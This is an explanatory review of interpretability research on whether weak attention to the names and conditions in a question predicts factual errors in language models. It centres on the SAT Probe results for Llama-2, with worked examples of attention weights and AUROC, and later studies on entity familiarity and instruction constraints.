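# Attention to constraint and context tokens as a warning of factual errors in language models

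## What is an attention weight, and how does a model recall a fact?

Large language models state falsehoods as fluently as facts, and researchers have looked inside the models for signs that separate the two. One candidate is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words when it produces the next one. *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) found that when the answer to a question depends on a name in it, weak attention to that name tends to go with a wrong answer. Other researchers report something similar when a model's summary departs from the source document. Attention is appealing partly because the model computes it anyway, so a detector that uses it needs little extra computation.

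A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a good model continues the prompt "LeBron James professionally plays" with "basketball". For simplicity, we treat each of the prompt's four words as one token. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state.

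Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, while the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. The layer adds the output of both to the vector it received:

hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to a token's hidden state, so researchers think of the successive hidden states as a running total, which they call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token.

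### One attention head

The attention part of a layer consists of parallel units called heads, each with its own learned matrices. Suppose that one head is updating the last token, "plays". It multiplies the hidden state of "plays" by one matrix to get a query vector, and the hidden states of all four tokens by a second matrix to get four key vectors. The dot product of the query with a key measures how well the two match. The head divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in the vectors, which keeps the scores in a manageable range. It then applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are the attention weights:

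A(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here qᵢ is the query of the token that the head is updating, kⱼ is the key of the token it draws on, and d is the number of entries in each. The sum runs over every token m up to and including i, because a model that writes from left to right cannot use later tokens. The weights from one token each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others.

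A weight fixes how much to take from a token. What the head takes comes from a third matrix, which turns each hidden state into a value vector, and a fourth, the output matrix, which converts the value to the format of the residual stream. The vector that the head moves from token j to token i is the attention contribution:

contribution(i, j) = A(i, j) × (xⱼ W_V) W_O

where xⱼ is the hidden state of token j, and W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices.

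As an invented example, let the query for "plays" be (2, 0, 2, 0) and the key for "James" be (2, 1, 1, 0). Their dot product is 4 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 6, and dividing by √4 gives a score of 3. Let the other three tokens have scores of 1, 0 and 1, and let each transformed value have two entries.

| Token | Score | e to the score | Attention weight | Transformed value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
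| LeBron | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | (1, 0) | (0.10, 0) |
| James | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 | (3, 4) | (2.28, 3.04) |
| professionally | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | (0, 5) | (0, 0.20) |
| plays | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.10) |
| Total | | 26.53 | 1.00 | | (2.38, 3.34) |

The head adds (2.38, 3.34) to the residual stream of "plays", and nearly all of it comes from "James", whose contribution has a length of 0.76 × 5 = 3.8. If the transformed value of "James" shrank to (0.3, 0.4) while the query and keys stayed the same, its contribution would have a length of only 0.38. Its weight would still be 0.76, so a picture of the attention weights would look the same.

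*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) studies attention sinks, tokens that collect a disproportionate share of the weight. Its detector computes scores from attention weights alone, yet it turned out to favour sinks with long value vectors. Yuksekgonul and colleagues plot the length of the contribution to compare right and wrong answers, but their detector, SAT Probe, uses the weights.

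### From "LeBron James" to "basketball"

The standard account of how a model recalls a fact comes mainly from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using about 1,200 factual prompts per model that the model completed correctly. They then disabled parts of the computation to see which were necessary for the answer.

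In the early layers, the hidden state at the last token of the name accumulates facts about the person. Attention combines "James" with "LeBron", and the MLPs add the stored facts. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes the MLP weights as a direct link from a name to its associated facts, so the name alone retrieves them. The MLPs have to add facts regardless of which one the prompt requires, because the hidden state at "James" cannot depend on later words such as "plays". Geva and colleagues checked this by translating hidden states into words. GPT-J's hidden state for "Joe Montana" yielded "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 top-ranked words at the end of a name were terms associated with the subject on Wikipedia. Switching off consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 cut that rate by about 88%, and switching off attention cut it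 by less than 30%.

From the middle layers onward, attention carries this material to the last token. The words that express the relation, "professionally plays", affect the last token first, and then the name does. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, in somewhat earlier layers, lowered that probability by 35% to 45%.

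Later layers then settle on the answer, though researchers disagree about whether attention heads or MLPs play the larger part. According to Geva and colleagues, the attention heads usually pick out "basketball" as they move information from "James". In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention output of at least one layer already had the final answer as its top word, against 31.3% for the MLPs. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the MLPs a larger part. For the prompt "The capital of France is", they found that heads in the middle-to-deep layers bring "France" to the last token, and a deep MLP then converts it to "Paris". In the basketball prompt, heads would similarly deliver the name and an MLP would turn it into the sport. Lv and colleagues also found a head that maps countries to capitals by itself,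 which brings their account closer to Geva's. In both accounts, the last token has to draw on the name, so weak attention to the name is a reason to suspect an error.

This sequence is a simplification. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied mainly a 2.8-billion-parameter model and found several mechanisms whose outputs add up. Some heads attend to the name and boost facts about it regardless of the question, so "basketball" gets a boost even when the question is about Michael Jordan's country. Others attend to the relation and boost sports in general when the question is about a sport. Strong attention to a name can therefore boost a fact that doesn't answer the question. The early steps may also vary between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that in models based on Alibaba's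 Qwen, the earliest attention layers matter more for recall than the early MLPs do.

Some prompts need an extra condition to have a single answer. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for", for example, needs a year. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, traced the year's influence in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by blocking attention to it from different positions. The name's tokens receive information about the year in the early-to-middle layers, and the last token also receives it directly from the middle layers onward. Most queries use both routes, so a detector that checks only the last token's attention to the year would miss part of its influence. Niwa and colleagues also caution that a head's attention can change without affecting the answer. This applies to every attention-based detector, so showing that a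 difference in weights affects the answer requires intervening on the head.

Most of this work uses models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and prompts that the model answers correctly. The findings may not carry over unchanged to much larger models. They also don't explain what goes wrong when a model makes an error, which is the question Yuksekgonul and colleagues started with.

### Two kinds of error

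If a model completes the prompt with "hockey", it makes a closed-book error, which is a wrong answer given from stored knowledge without a source text to consult. A contextual hallucination is a statement that the supplied text contradicts or does not support. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) collects examples from Llama-2 13B, an open model from Meta. In one example, a news article predicted "six to nine hurricanes", but the model's summary gave six to 11.

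A contextual hallucination can be true. CH-Wang and colleagues give the example of a story in which a man buys his wife a Nubian goat. A summary that calls the Nubian a British breed is factually correct, but nothing in the story supports it. In their data, unsupported additions like this were 1.8 times as common as contradictions and easier to detect.

For a closed-book error, the natural measurement is attention to the name or condition in the question. For a contextual hallucination, it is attention to the supplied text, which the lookback ratio compares with attention to the words the model has just written.

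### Probes and how to score them

Many of the competing detectors are probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal values of a larger model, while the larger model stays fixed. Probes usually use logistic regression, which multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

To train a probe, researchers collect answers, label each as right or wrong, record the hidden states and fit the probe's weights to the labels. They then test it on unseen answers. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) did this for contextual hallucinations in *Grounding Probes*, with 15,090 labelled responses for training and 2,700 for testing. Their hidden states came from a separate model that reads the source and the finished response, whereas most probes use hidden states from the model that wrote the answer.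 Testing on unseen answers matters because a hidden state has thousands of entries, enough for a probe to memorise its training data. Their probe scored 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training data than on the test data until they compressed each hidden state to 512 numbers, which reduced the gap to about 0.01.

Those scores are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the standard measure in this field. An AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.0. Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.879 to 0.894, depending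 on which model supplied the hidden states.

An AUROC measures only ranking. If all five scores above were divided by ten, it would stay at 0.83, but the scores would no longer work as probabilities and a fixed alarm threshold of 0.5 would catch nothing. An AUROC also doesn't show the effect of errors being rare. About 35% of the test responses in *Grounding Probes* contained a hallucination. For the two text generators whose rate was near 10%, the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are right, was about 0.40 at the default threshold, compared with 0.74 to 0.76 for the whole test set. Even a detector with a good AUROC is likely to raise many false alarms when used on a model that seldom errs.

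### Two things called "attention probe"

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about attention because they use the word to mean different things. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found attention a poor guide to errors in models that answer questions about images. A classifier on attention from all 32 layers reached an AUROC of 0.725, against 0.956 for a probe on a single hidden state. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) found that "attention probing" beat an ordinary linear probe on hidden states by as much as 23 points on a 100-point AUROC scale.

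Mann and colleagues tested an attention-map detector. Its inputs are the model's own attention weights, such as the 0.76 in the table above, or summaries of them. SAT Probe belongs to this family. Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained an attention-pooling probe, which never sees those weights. It takes the hidden states of all the tokens in the prompt and learns for itself how to average them:

pooled state = Σⱼ αⱼ hⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)

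The formula uses the same softmax as an attention head, but the query q is a parameter of the probe. The probe might put 0.9 of its weight on "plays" because the hidden state there is most useful for predicting errors. That weight would not measure how strongly the model itself attended to "LeBron James".

The shared name is partly a historical accident. CH-Wang and colleagues published the formula in 2023 as an "attention-pooling probe". EleutherAI's *attention probes* and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) both trace the design to a 2025 paper by Kantamneni and colleagues and call it an "attention probe".

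Learned pooling can make a probe much more accurate. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), an attention-pooling probe predicted the final answer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 88% accuracy, compared with 32% for a linear probe. The same kind of probe did no better than chance when trained on random labels, which suggests that it was reading information already in the hidden states. In EleutherAI's tests on two small Gemma models, however, probes with eight learned queries mostly beat a plain average over tokens, but on one group of datasets they were not clearly better than a probe on the last token alone.

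## Does weak attention to the words that constrain an answer predict a wrong answer?

Weak attention to the words that a correct answer depends on predicts errors in Meta's Llama-2 models from 2023, but only about as well as a much simpler signal, the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built SAT Probe, a detector that uses only the model's attention to those words. It reached an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.9 on most of their question types, and the answer's probability usually did slightly better.

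### Questions as lists of constraints

Geva and colleagues had studied how a model recalls a fact correctly. To study errors, Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted to record which requirement an answer failed to meet, as well as whether it was wrong. They therefore treated a question as a constraint satisfaction problem, the computer science term for finding something that meets every condition on a list. A factual question becomes a set of pairs:

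(C₁, V₁), (C₂, V₂), …, (C_K, V_K)

Each constraint consists of a string of prompt tokens C, which names an entity or condition, and a verifier V, which returns 1 if the model's answer meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is a factual error if any verifier returns 0.

A question about who directed *Titanic* has one constraint, the film's title, and its verifier checks whether the answer is James Cameron. A request for a book that Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two constraints, the author and the dates, each with its own verifier. If a model answers *The Old Man and the Sea*, which Hemingway published in 1952, the answer counts as an error, but the verifiers show that the model got the author right.

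Under this framing, a question might be hard for two reasons. One is that the entity may be obscure and so have appeared rarely in the model's training data. Nobody outside Meta can count how often a name occurs in Llama-2's training data, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead counted the site links on the entity's page in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and called this number popularity. Michael Jordan has more than 90 links, and the Finnish player Kimmo Muurinen has fewer than 10. Llama-2 gave the right birth year more often for popular basketball players, and its larger versions did better than the smaller ones on less popular players.

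A question may also be hard because it has few correct answers. Some pairs of first and last letters fit many English words, and others fit hardly any. All the models did worse when fewer words fit.

### Attention and accuracy rise together

In their first experiments, Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked a model for the birth years of basketball players. For each layer, they measured the length of the attention contribution from the player's name to the last token of the prompt. They compared the 25 answers in which the model was most confident with the 25 in which it was least confident. The name contributed far more to the confident answers, which tended to be right. They then grouped all the questions by the total contribution across layers, and accuracy rose from the lowest groups to the highest. They point out that more attention could instead have been associated with more hallucination.

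The attention weights on a player's name also predicted the player's popularity. The test used 4,022 players with at least 15 site links and a lasso regression, a linear regression that sets many of its coefficients to zero. On players that the regression had not seen, the rank correlation between predicted and actual popularity was at least 0.65 in all three sizes of Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 unrelated ones. A detector that uses these weights might therefore be doing little more than recognising famous names.

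Finally, they gave the same questions to two sizes of Llama-2 at a time. When both models attended strongly to the name, both were usually right, and when both attended weakly, both were usually wrong. When the larger model attended more strongly than the smaller one, it was often the only one to answer correctly. They conclude that larger models pay more attention to constraints and answer correctly more often. The attention totals were scaled to the maximum in the dataset, so the finding is about relative attention. It covers only three models from one family and one kind of question.

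### How SAT Probe turns attention into a score

One example is the question of when the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr. was born. The prompt ends with the start of a reply, "The player was born in", so the next token should begin the year. SAT Probe uses the attention weights at that point, before the model has written any of the answer.

For each head in each layer, the method takes the attention weights from the last prompt token to the tokens of the name and keeps only the largest. In an invented example, if one head gives 0.02 to "Kelly", 0.11 to "Oubre" and 0.01 to "Jr.", the feature for that head is 0.11. Taking the maximum avoids deciding in advance which part of a name matters. Earlier research had pointed to the last token of a name as the most important, but for this player "Oubre" drew the most attention and "Jr." very little.

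The result is one number per head and layer. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which makes 1,024 numbers, and the 70B model has 80 layers of 64 heads, which makes 5,120. After rescaling each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the training questions, SAT Probe combines them by logistic regression:

P(constraint met) = σ(w · A + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here A is the list of attention features, w holds one learned coefficient for each feature, and b is a constant. The smallest dataset has 756 questions, fewer than the number of features in any of the models, so an ordinary regression could fit the training data by chance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and pushes many of them to exactly zero. They trained a separate probe for each model and question type, and averaged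 the results over ten random splits into training and test data.

The regression's coefficients can be negative, so strong attention from some heads can count as a sign of error. A high AUROC therefore shows that the pattern of attention to the constraint predicts correctness, but not necessarily that weak attention predicts errors. The direct evidence for the latter comes from the basketball experiments.

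Another version uses the lengths of the attention contributions instead of the weights. The two versions scored within 0.05 of each other on questions with one constraint, but the version with weights usually scored higher on questions with two.

For a question with several constraints, SAT Probe estimates the probability that the answer meets each one and multiplies the results. If it gives a book a 0.9 probability of having the right author and 0.5 of having the right publication date, it gives the whole answer 0.45. This is correct only if the constraints are met independently, and for the book questions they can't be. The verifiers look up the model's answer in Wikidata and both return 0 if no such book exists, so an invented title fails both constraints. In an extreme case where each constraint is met half the time and they always succeed or fail together, the true probability is 0.5,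 but the product is 0.25. This dependence may have little effect on the AUROCs below, which measure only ranking, but it makes the product unreliable as a probability.

### The questions and the results

The ten datasets contain more than 40,000 prompts. In seven of them, each prompt has one constraint. Yuksekgonul and colleagues drew four of these seven from Wikidata and three from CounterFact, an existing collection of factual prompts. They left out basketball players with fewer than five site links, partly to avoid facts so obscure that the models would almost always fail. For all seven, the verifier accepts an answer only if its first tokens exactly match those of the reference answer.

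They compared SAT Probe with the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer) and, where they had the data, with popularity. A combined detector adds confidence to the attention features. The table gives results for the smallest and largest models as 7B / 70B.

| Question | Prompts | Answers right | SAT Probe | Confidence | Popularity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 13,631 | 18% / 66% | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.91 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.82 / 0.91 |
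| Football team's founding year | 8,825 | 13% / 38% | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.85 |
| Film's director | 12,197 | 58% / 86% | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.90 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.90 / 0.80 |
| Song's performer | 2,813 | 22% / 44% | 0.88 / 0.79 | 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.93 / 0.85 |
| Organisation's headquarters | 756 | 61% / 66% | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.74 | n/a | 0.84 / 0.77 |
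| Person's citizenship | 958 | 63% / 69% | 0.71 / 0.78 | 0.51 / 0.58 | n/a | 0.76 / 0.70 |
| Person's mother tongue | 919 | 48% / 46% | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.89 / 0.82 | n/a | 0.98 / 0.97 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe SAT Probe as comparable to confidence but slightly weaker, which is true of most individual comparisons but not of the average. Across three models (7B, 13B and 70B) and seven question types, confidence scored higher in 14 of the 21 comparisons, SAT Probe scored higher in six, and they tied in one. All six were on citizenship or mother tongue. SAT Probe trailed by the most, 0.10, on films with the 7B model (0.80 against 0.90) and on basketball players with the 70B model. Averaged over all seven question types, SAT Probe led by 0.01 to 0.02 at each model size. Without citizenship and mother tongue, confidence led by 0.04 to 0.05.

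Confidence predicted errors on the citizenship prompts barely better than guessing, at 0.51 for the 7B model. The prompts' awkward wording, as in "Mahmoud Fawzi has a citizenship from", may partly explain this, because the model's probability may reflect uncertainty about how to continue the phrase as well as about the country.

Detectors based on attention and confidence make different mistakes. Some wrong answers came with high confidence and almost no attention to the constraint, which is where a second signal would be most useful. The combined detector was the best or joint best in most comparisons, but attention added almost nothing to confidence for basketball players and songs. For headquarters, the combined detector improved on confidence by 0.03 to 0.07, and for films with the 70B model it raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.80. For citizenship with the 70B model, adding confidence to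 attention lowered it from 0.78 to 0.70. Some instability isn't surprising with 958 questions and more than 5,000 features.

### Is it just popularity?

Attention might predict errors only because well-known names attract more attention and the model knows more about them. In that case, it would not show how the model handled a particular question. Popularity alone scored between 0.67 and 0.77 on the four Wikidata datasets with the 13B model, so it is a serious alternative explanation.

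SAT Probe beat popularity on all four datasets at every model size. The margin was wide for songs with the 7B model (0.88 against 0.74) and tiny for football teams with the 70B model (0.77 against 0.76). The probe is therefore probably not just estimating site links. But site links are a crude measure of how often a name occurs in the training data, and attention may be a better one. A film's title could also appear thousands of times in the training data and its director's name rarely, which a count for the title alone would miss.

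A stricter test would compare right and wrong answers about equally popular entities, or measure how much attention improves a detector that already uses popularity. Yuksekgonul and colleagues combined attention with confidence, not popularity, so their detector doesn't show whether attention helps predict errors beyond what popularity already predicts. The next section covers why familiar names draw more attention.

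### What happens to 1,000 film questions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also report the error rate among the fifth of answers with the lowest scores, which is easier to interpret than an AUROC of 0.73 and closer to how someone would use a detector.

The 70B model gave the wrong director for 14% of films, or 140 in every 1,000. Suppose SAT Probe flags the lowest-scored fifth of 1,000 answers. In the experiment, 34% of that fifth were wrong, so 68 of the 200 flagged answers would be errors, compared with 28 if 200 answers were picked at random. But the other 132 flagged answers, about two in three, would be correct, and 72 errors would remain among the 800 unflagged answers, an error rate of 9%.

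Flagging by confidence gives the same 34%. The combined detector reaches 39%, which would catch 78 errors and wrongly flag 122 answers.

The 7B model got nearly every song question in the lowest-scored fifth wrong, but this is less impressive given that it got 78% of all song questions wrong. When a model makes fewer errors, a larger share of the warnings are false alarms. For films, the ranking also got worse with size. Accuracy rose from 58% for the 7B model to 86% for the 70B model, while SAT Probe's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.73.

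### Could the mother-tongue result be a shortcut?

The probe's 0.98 on mother tongue is far higher than any other result. The probe may be recognising something easier there, such as the language a name comes from, instead of predicting errors.

The models' accuracy on the native-language prompts didn't improve with size. It was 48% for the 7B model and 46% for both larger ones, whereas accuracy on basketball players rose from 18% to 66%. A model with ten times as many parameters should store more people's native languages, so something other than stored knowledge may be deciding many of the labels. The only other question type on which attention predicted errors better than confidence did was citizenship, where a name can also hint at the answer.

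Other research shows that models do use names in this way. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) report in *E-BERT* that BERT, an older language model from Google, gave Italian as the native language of Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. To find out how often BERT could guess the answer from a name alone, they asked it in which language each part of a person's name is common. They deleted a question if its correct answer was among BERT's top three guesses about the name, which removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

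CounterFact, the source of the mother-tongue prompts, has a related problem. According to *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), GPT-2 XL may have relied on a shortcut for about 510 of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts it answered correctly. The wording of the prompt favoured the answer in 335 cases, the name did in 155, and both did in 20. These counts cover many kinds of fact, so they don't give the share for mother-tongue prompts.

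A shortcut could raise SAT Probe's score. Exact matching might accept most of the model's answers for people with French names and reject most of them for people with Russian names. If some heads also attend differently to French and Russian names, the probe could separate right answers from wrong ones just by the language of the name. Nobody has shown that this happens in Llama-2. One test would be to remove the giveaway names, as Poerner and colleagues did, and retrain the probe. Another would be to train a classifier on the names alone. If that classifier scored close to 0.98, the attention weights would be adding little.

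### Which constraint did the answer break?

Confidence is one number for the whole answer, so it can't show which part of a question the model got wrong. SAT Probe gives a separate score for each constraint, which may be its clearest advantage.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on three datasets with two constraints each: books by a given author from a given period (1,492 prompts), Nobel Prize winners born in a given city (1,290), and words with a given first and last letter (1,352). For the words, a program checks the letters. For the other two, the verifier looks up the model's answer in Wikidata, and GPT-3.5 judges whether the relevant entry includes what the question required, such as the author or prize. No Llama-2 model got more than 36% of the answers right on any of the three datasets.

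With the 13B model, SAT Probe predicted whether a book had the right author with an AUROC of 0.87, and whether it had the right date with 0.70. For words, it predicted whether the first letter was right with an AUROC of 0.93, and the last letter with 0.61. Errors in the last letter may be harder to predict because the probe uses attention from just before the answer begins, when the model is about to generate the start of the word. If the word takes several tokens, the model generates its ending later. The gap was smaller with the 70B model, at 0.88 for the first letter and 0.75 for the last.

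When the scores for the two constraints are multiplied to judge the whole answer, SAT Probe performs better relative to confidence than it did on simpler questions. It scored higher than confidence on words at every model size, by 0.04 to 0.11, and on books with the 7B and 70B models. Confidence scored higher on Nobel winners with the two larger models. The combined detector scored highest in most cases, with a maximum of 0.87 for books with the 13B model.

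### Stopping early and sharing one detector

Attention weights become available layer by layer, so a detector can make a prediction before the model finishes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues retrained SAT Probe on only the layers up to a certain depth. For the 7B and 13B models, the first half of the layers was enough to match the full probe on most datasets. A system could therefore abandon a flagged question halfway, or pass it to a larger model, and save half of the computing time on that question. For the 70B model, the later layers carried more of the signal, and stopping early reduced accuracy somewhat. The saving applies only to flagged questions, and in the film example the model would have answered most of those correctly.

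Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained one probe on a mixture of all seven single-constraint datasets. With the 7B model, no AUROC fell by more than 0.03, but the losses grew with model size. With the 70B model, AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69 for songs, from 0.74 to 0.66 for headquarters, from 0.73 to 0.67 for films and from 0.77 to 0.71 for football teams. The football result is below the 0.76 achieved using popularity alone. They call the changes minor, which fits the smallest model better than the largest.

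The shared probe was trained on examples of every question type it was tested on. Its results therefore don't show how well it would do on a new type, such as questions about the capital of a country or the inventor of a device.

### Limits of the original experiments

Using SAT Probe requires identifying the constraint tokens. In a template such as "Tell me the director of the movie Titanic", a program can find them by position. Ordinary questions vary more in form, so they would need an extra step to extract the constraints, and that step would make some mistakes. The framework also covers only questions in which every constraint must hold, not those in which meeting either of two conditions is enough.

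Exact matching labels a correct answer as wrong if its form is unexpected, and a probe trained on these labels can learn to predict the form. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge this and chose prompts that lead the model towards a standard form. This should work well when the answer is a year, but less well when it is the name of a country or language.

"Attention Satisfies" compares SAT Probe with confidence and popularity, but not with a probe on the hidden states. A hidden-state probe is a harder baseline to beat, because the last token's hidden state already includes whatever the attention heads have moved there. A later section examines this comparison.

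### Tests on other models and other constraints

Researchers have since measured attention to constraints in other models, and their results point in different directions.

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) is the closest to a re-test. Marín wrote 300 questions about financial compliance, medical protocols and transport rules, each with one correct and one incorrect single-token answer. He appended each answer in turn and measured attention from the answer to the constraint words, which are the words in the question that determine the correct answer. In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Mistral, the constraint words received 0.60 to 0.65 of the attention when the answer was correct and 0.42 to 0.46 when it was incorrect.

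This agrees with the Llama-2 finding, but it is weaker evidence than it looks from the numbers. Marín chose the answers, so a model that would have answered correctly still counts as "incorrect" whenever it received the wrong token. Marín also measured attention after the answer was given, with the answer token as the query, so a correct answer may attend more to the constraint simply because the two words are related. SAT Probe predicts errors before the model answers, and Marín's experiment doesn't show whether that would work in these models.

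*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) studies how training a model on new facts can make it hallucinate more. It measures the model's attention to a person's name as the model begins to state a fact about that person. Mixing a small amount of material the model already knew into the last stage of training restored attention to the name and reduced hallucinations. Hallucinations also fall as attention rises in Llama-2, but training changes many things in a model at once, so the restored attention may not be what reduced them here.

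The link between weak attention and errors also holds for some instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found that models often break simple instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, when they reason step by step before answering. On one benchmark, reasoning reduced the share of instructions that Llama 3 8B followed from 75.2% to 59.0%. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the words that state each constraint, which SAT Probe assumes are already known, and compared attention to those words with and without reasoning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, attention fell more when reasoning made the answer worse than when it made the answer better, mainly in the early and middle layers.

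Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found the reverse. Seven models attended more to requirements added to maths problems in failed attempts than in successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end of the solution. To create the requirements, the researchers took problems that a model had solved and described features of its own solution, such as the length or a keyword. The model's original solution already met these requirements, but the model got some of the problems wrong once they were added.

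The conflict probably arises because constraint words differ in how much they help the model answer. A model needs a film's title to retrieve its director, but a requirement to use a certain keyword doesn't help it solve an equation. Because attention weights add up to 1, attention to the requirement also leaves less for the problem itself. In a related test with keyword requirements alone, models met more than 94% of the requirements on average but solved only 84% of the problems. A detector that treats low attention to any constraint as a warning would therefore be misleading on such tasks.

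*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a model that was told not to use a certain word, and found that average attention to the prohibition did not predict whether the model obeyed. In the group of prompts where most failures occurred, the forbidden word inside the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model went on to use it and 0.012 when it didn't. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over all heads, which could hide a few heads that do differ. SAT Probe gives each head its own coefficient for this reason, and might detect such a difference.

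None of these experiments reran SAT Probe on its original questions with a newer model, so its AUROCs remain results for Llama-2.

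## Why does a model attend less to a name it does not know?

A model seems to encode early whether it knows a name, and this affects how much later attention heads attend to the name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found vectors inside Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 that separate known names from unknown ones. When they added the vector for unknown names to the hidden state of a name the model knew, attention to that name usually fell. This may explain why Yuksekgonul and colleagues had found that Llama-2 attended more to the names of popular basketball players than to those of obscure ones.

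### Finding a direction for "unknown"

Ferrando and colleagues searched the hidden states with sparse autoencoders. These are networks that rewrite a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number is the activation of one "latent", and each latent has a fixed direction, which is a vector of the same length as the hidden state. The hidden state x is roughly the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its activation:

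x ≈ a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + b

Here the a's are the activations, the u's are the directions and b is a constant vector. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and having many active latents. Because only a few latents are active at once, researchers can often work out what a latent represents from the text that activates it.

To find latents for familiarity, Ferrando and colleagues needed names that a model knew and names that it didn't. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and tested the model on several attributes of each, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded entities with exactly one right answer, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

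They then looked at the last token of each name and gave every latent a separation score:

unknown separation score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

The known separation score is the same difference with the sign reversed. A hypothetical latent that is active on 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones has an unknown separation score of 0.75 for players. If it scores 0.70 on films, 0.60 on songs and 0.40 on cities, its minimum is 0.40. Ferrando and colleagues searched all layers for the latent with the highest minimum, so that it had to separate known from unknown entities of all four kinds. They excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of the tokens in random text.

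The search found a known-entity latent and an unknown-entity latent for each model. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent is active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity latent is active on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Two checks support this reading of the latents. The first used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity latent was active for 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, while the known-entity latent was active for only 6%, 22% and 13%. The unknown-entity latent is still far from a complete detector, since it missed between about a quarter and a half of the songs. Obscure names tend to contain unlikely sequences of tokens, so the second check was whether the latents merely track how predictable a token is. On ordinary web text, the correlation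 between a latent's activation and the token's probability never exceeded 0.07.

### The heads that extract attributes

Ferrando and colleagues next looked for the attention heads that carry facts from the name to the last token. They ran the model on a prompt with a known name, saved a head's output and inserted it into a run with an unknown name. If the answer shifted towards the one for the known name, the head was carrying relevant information.

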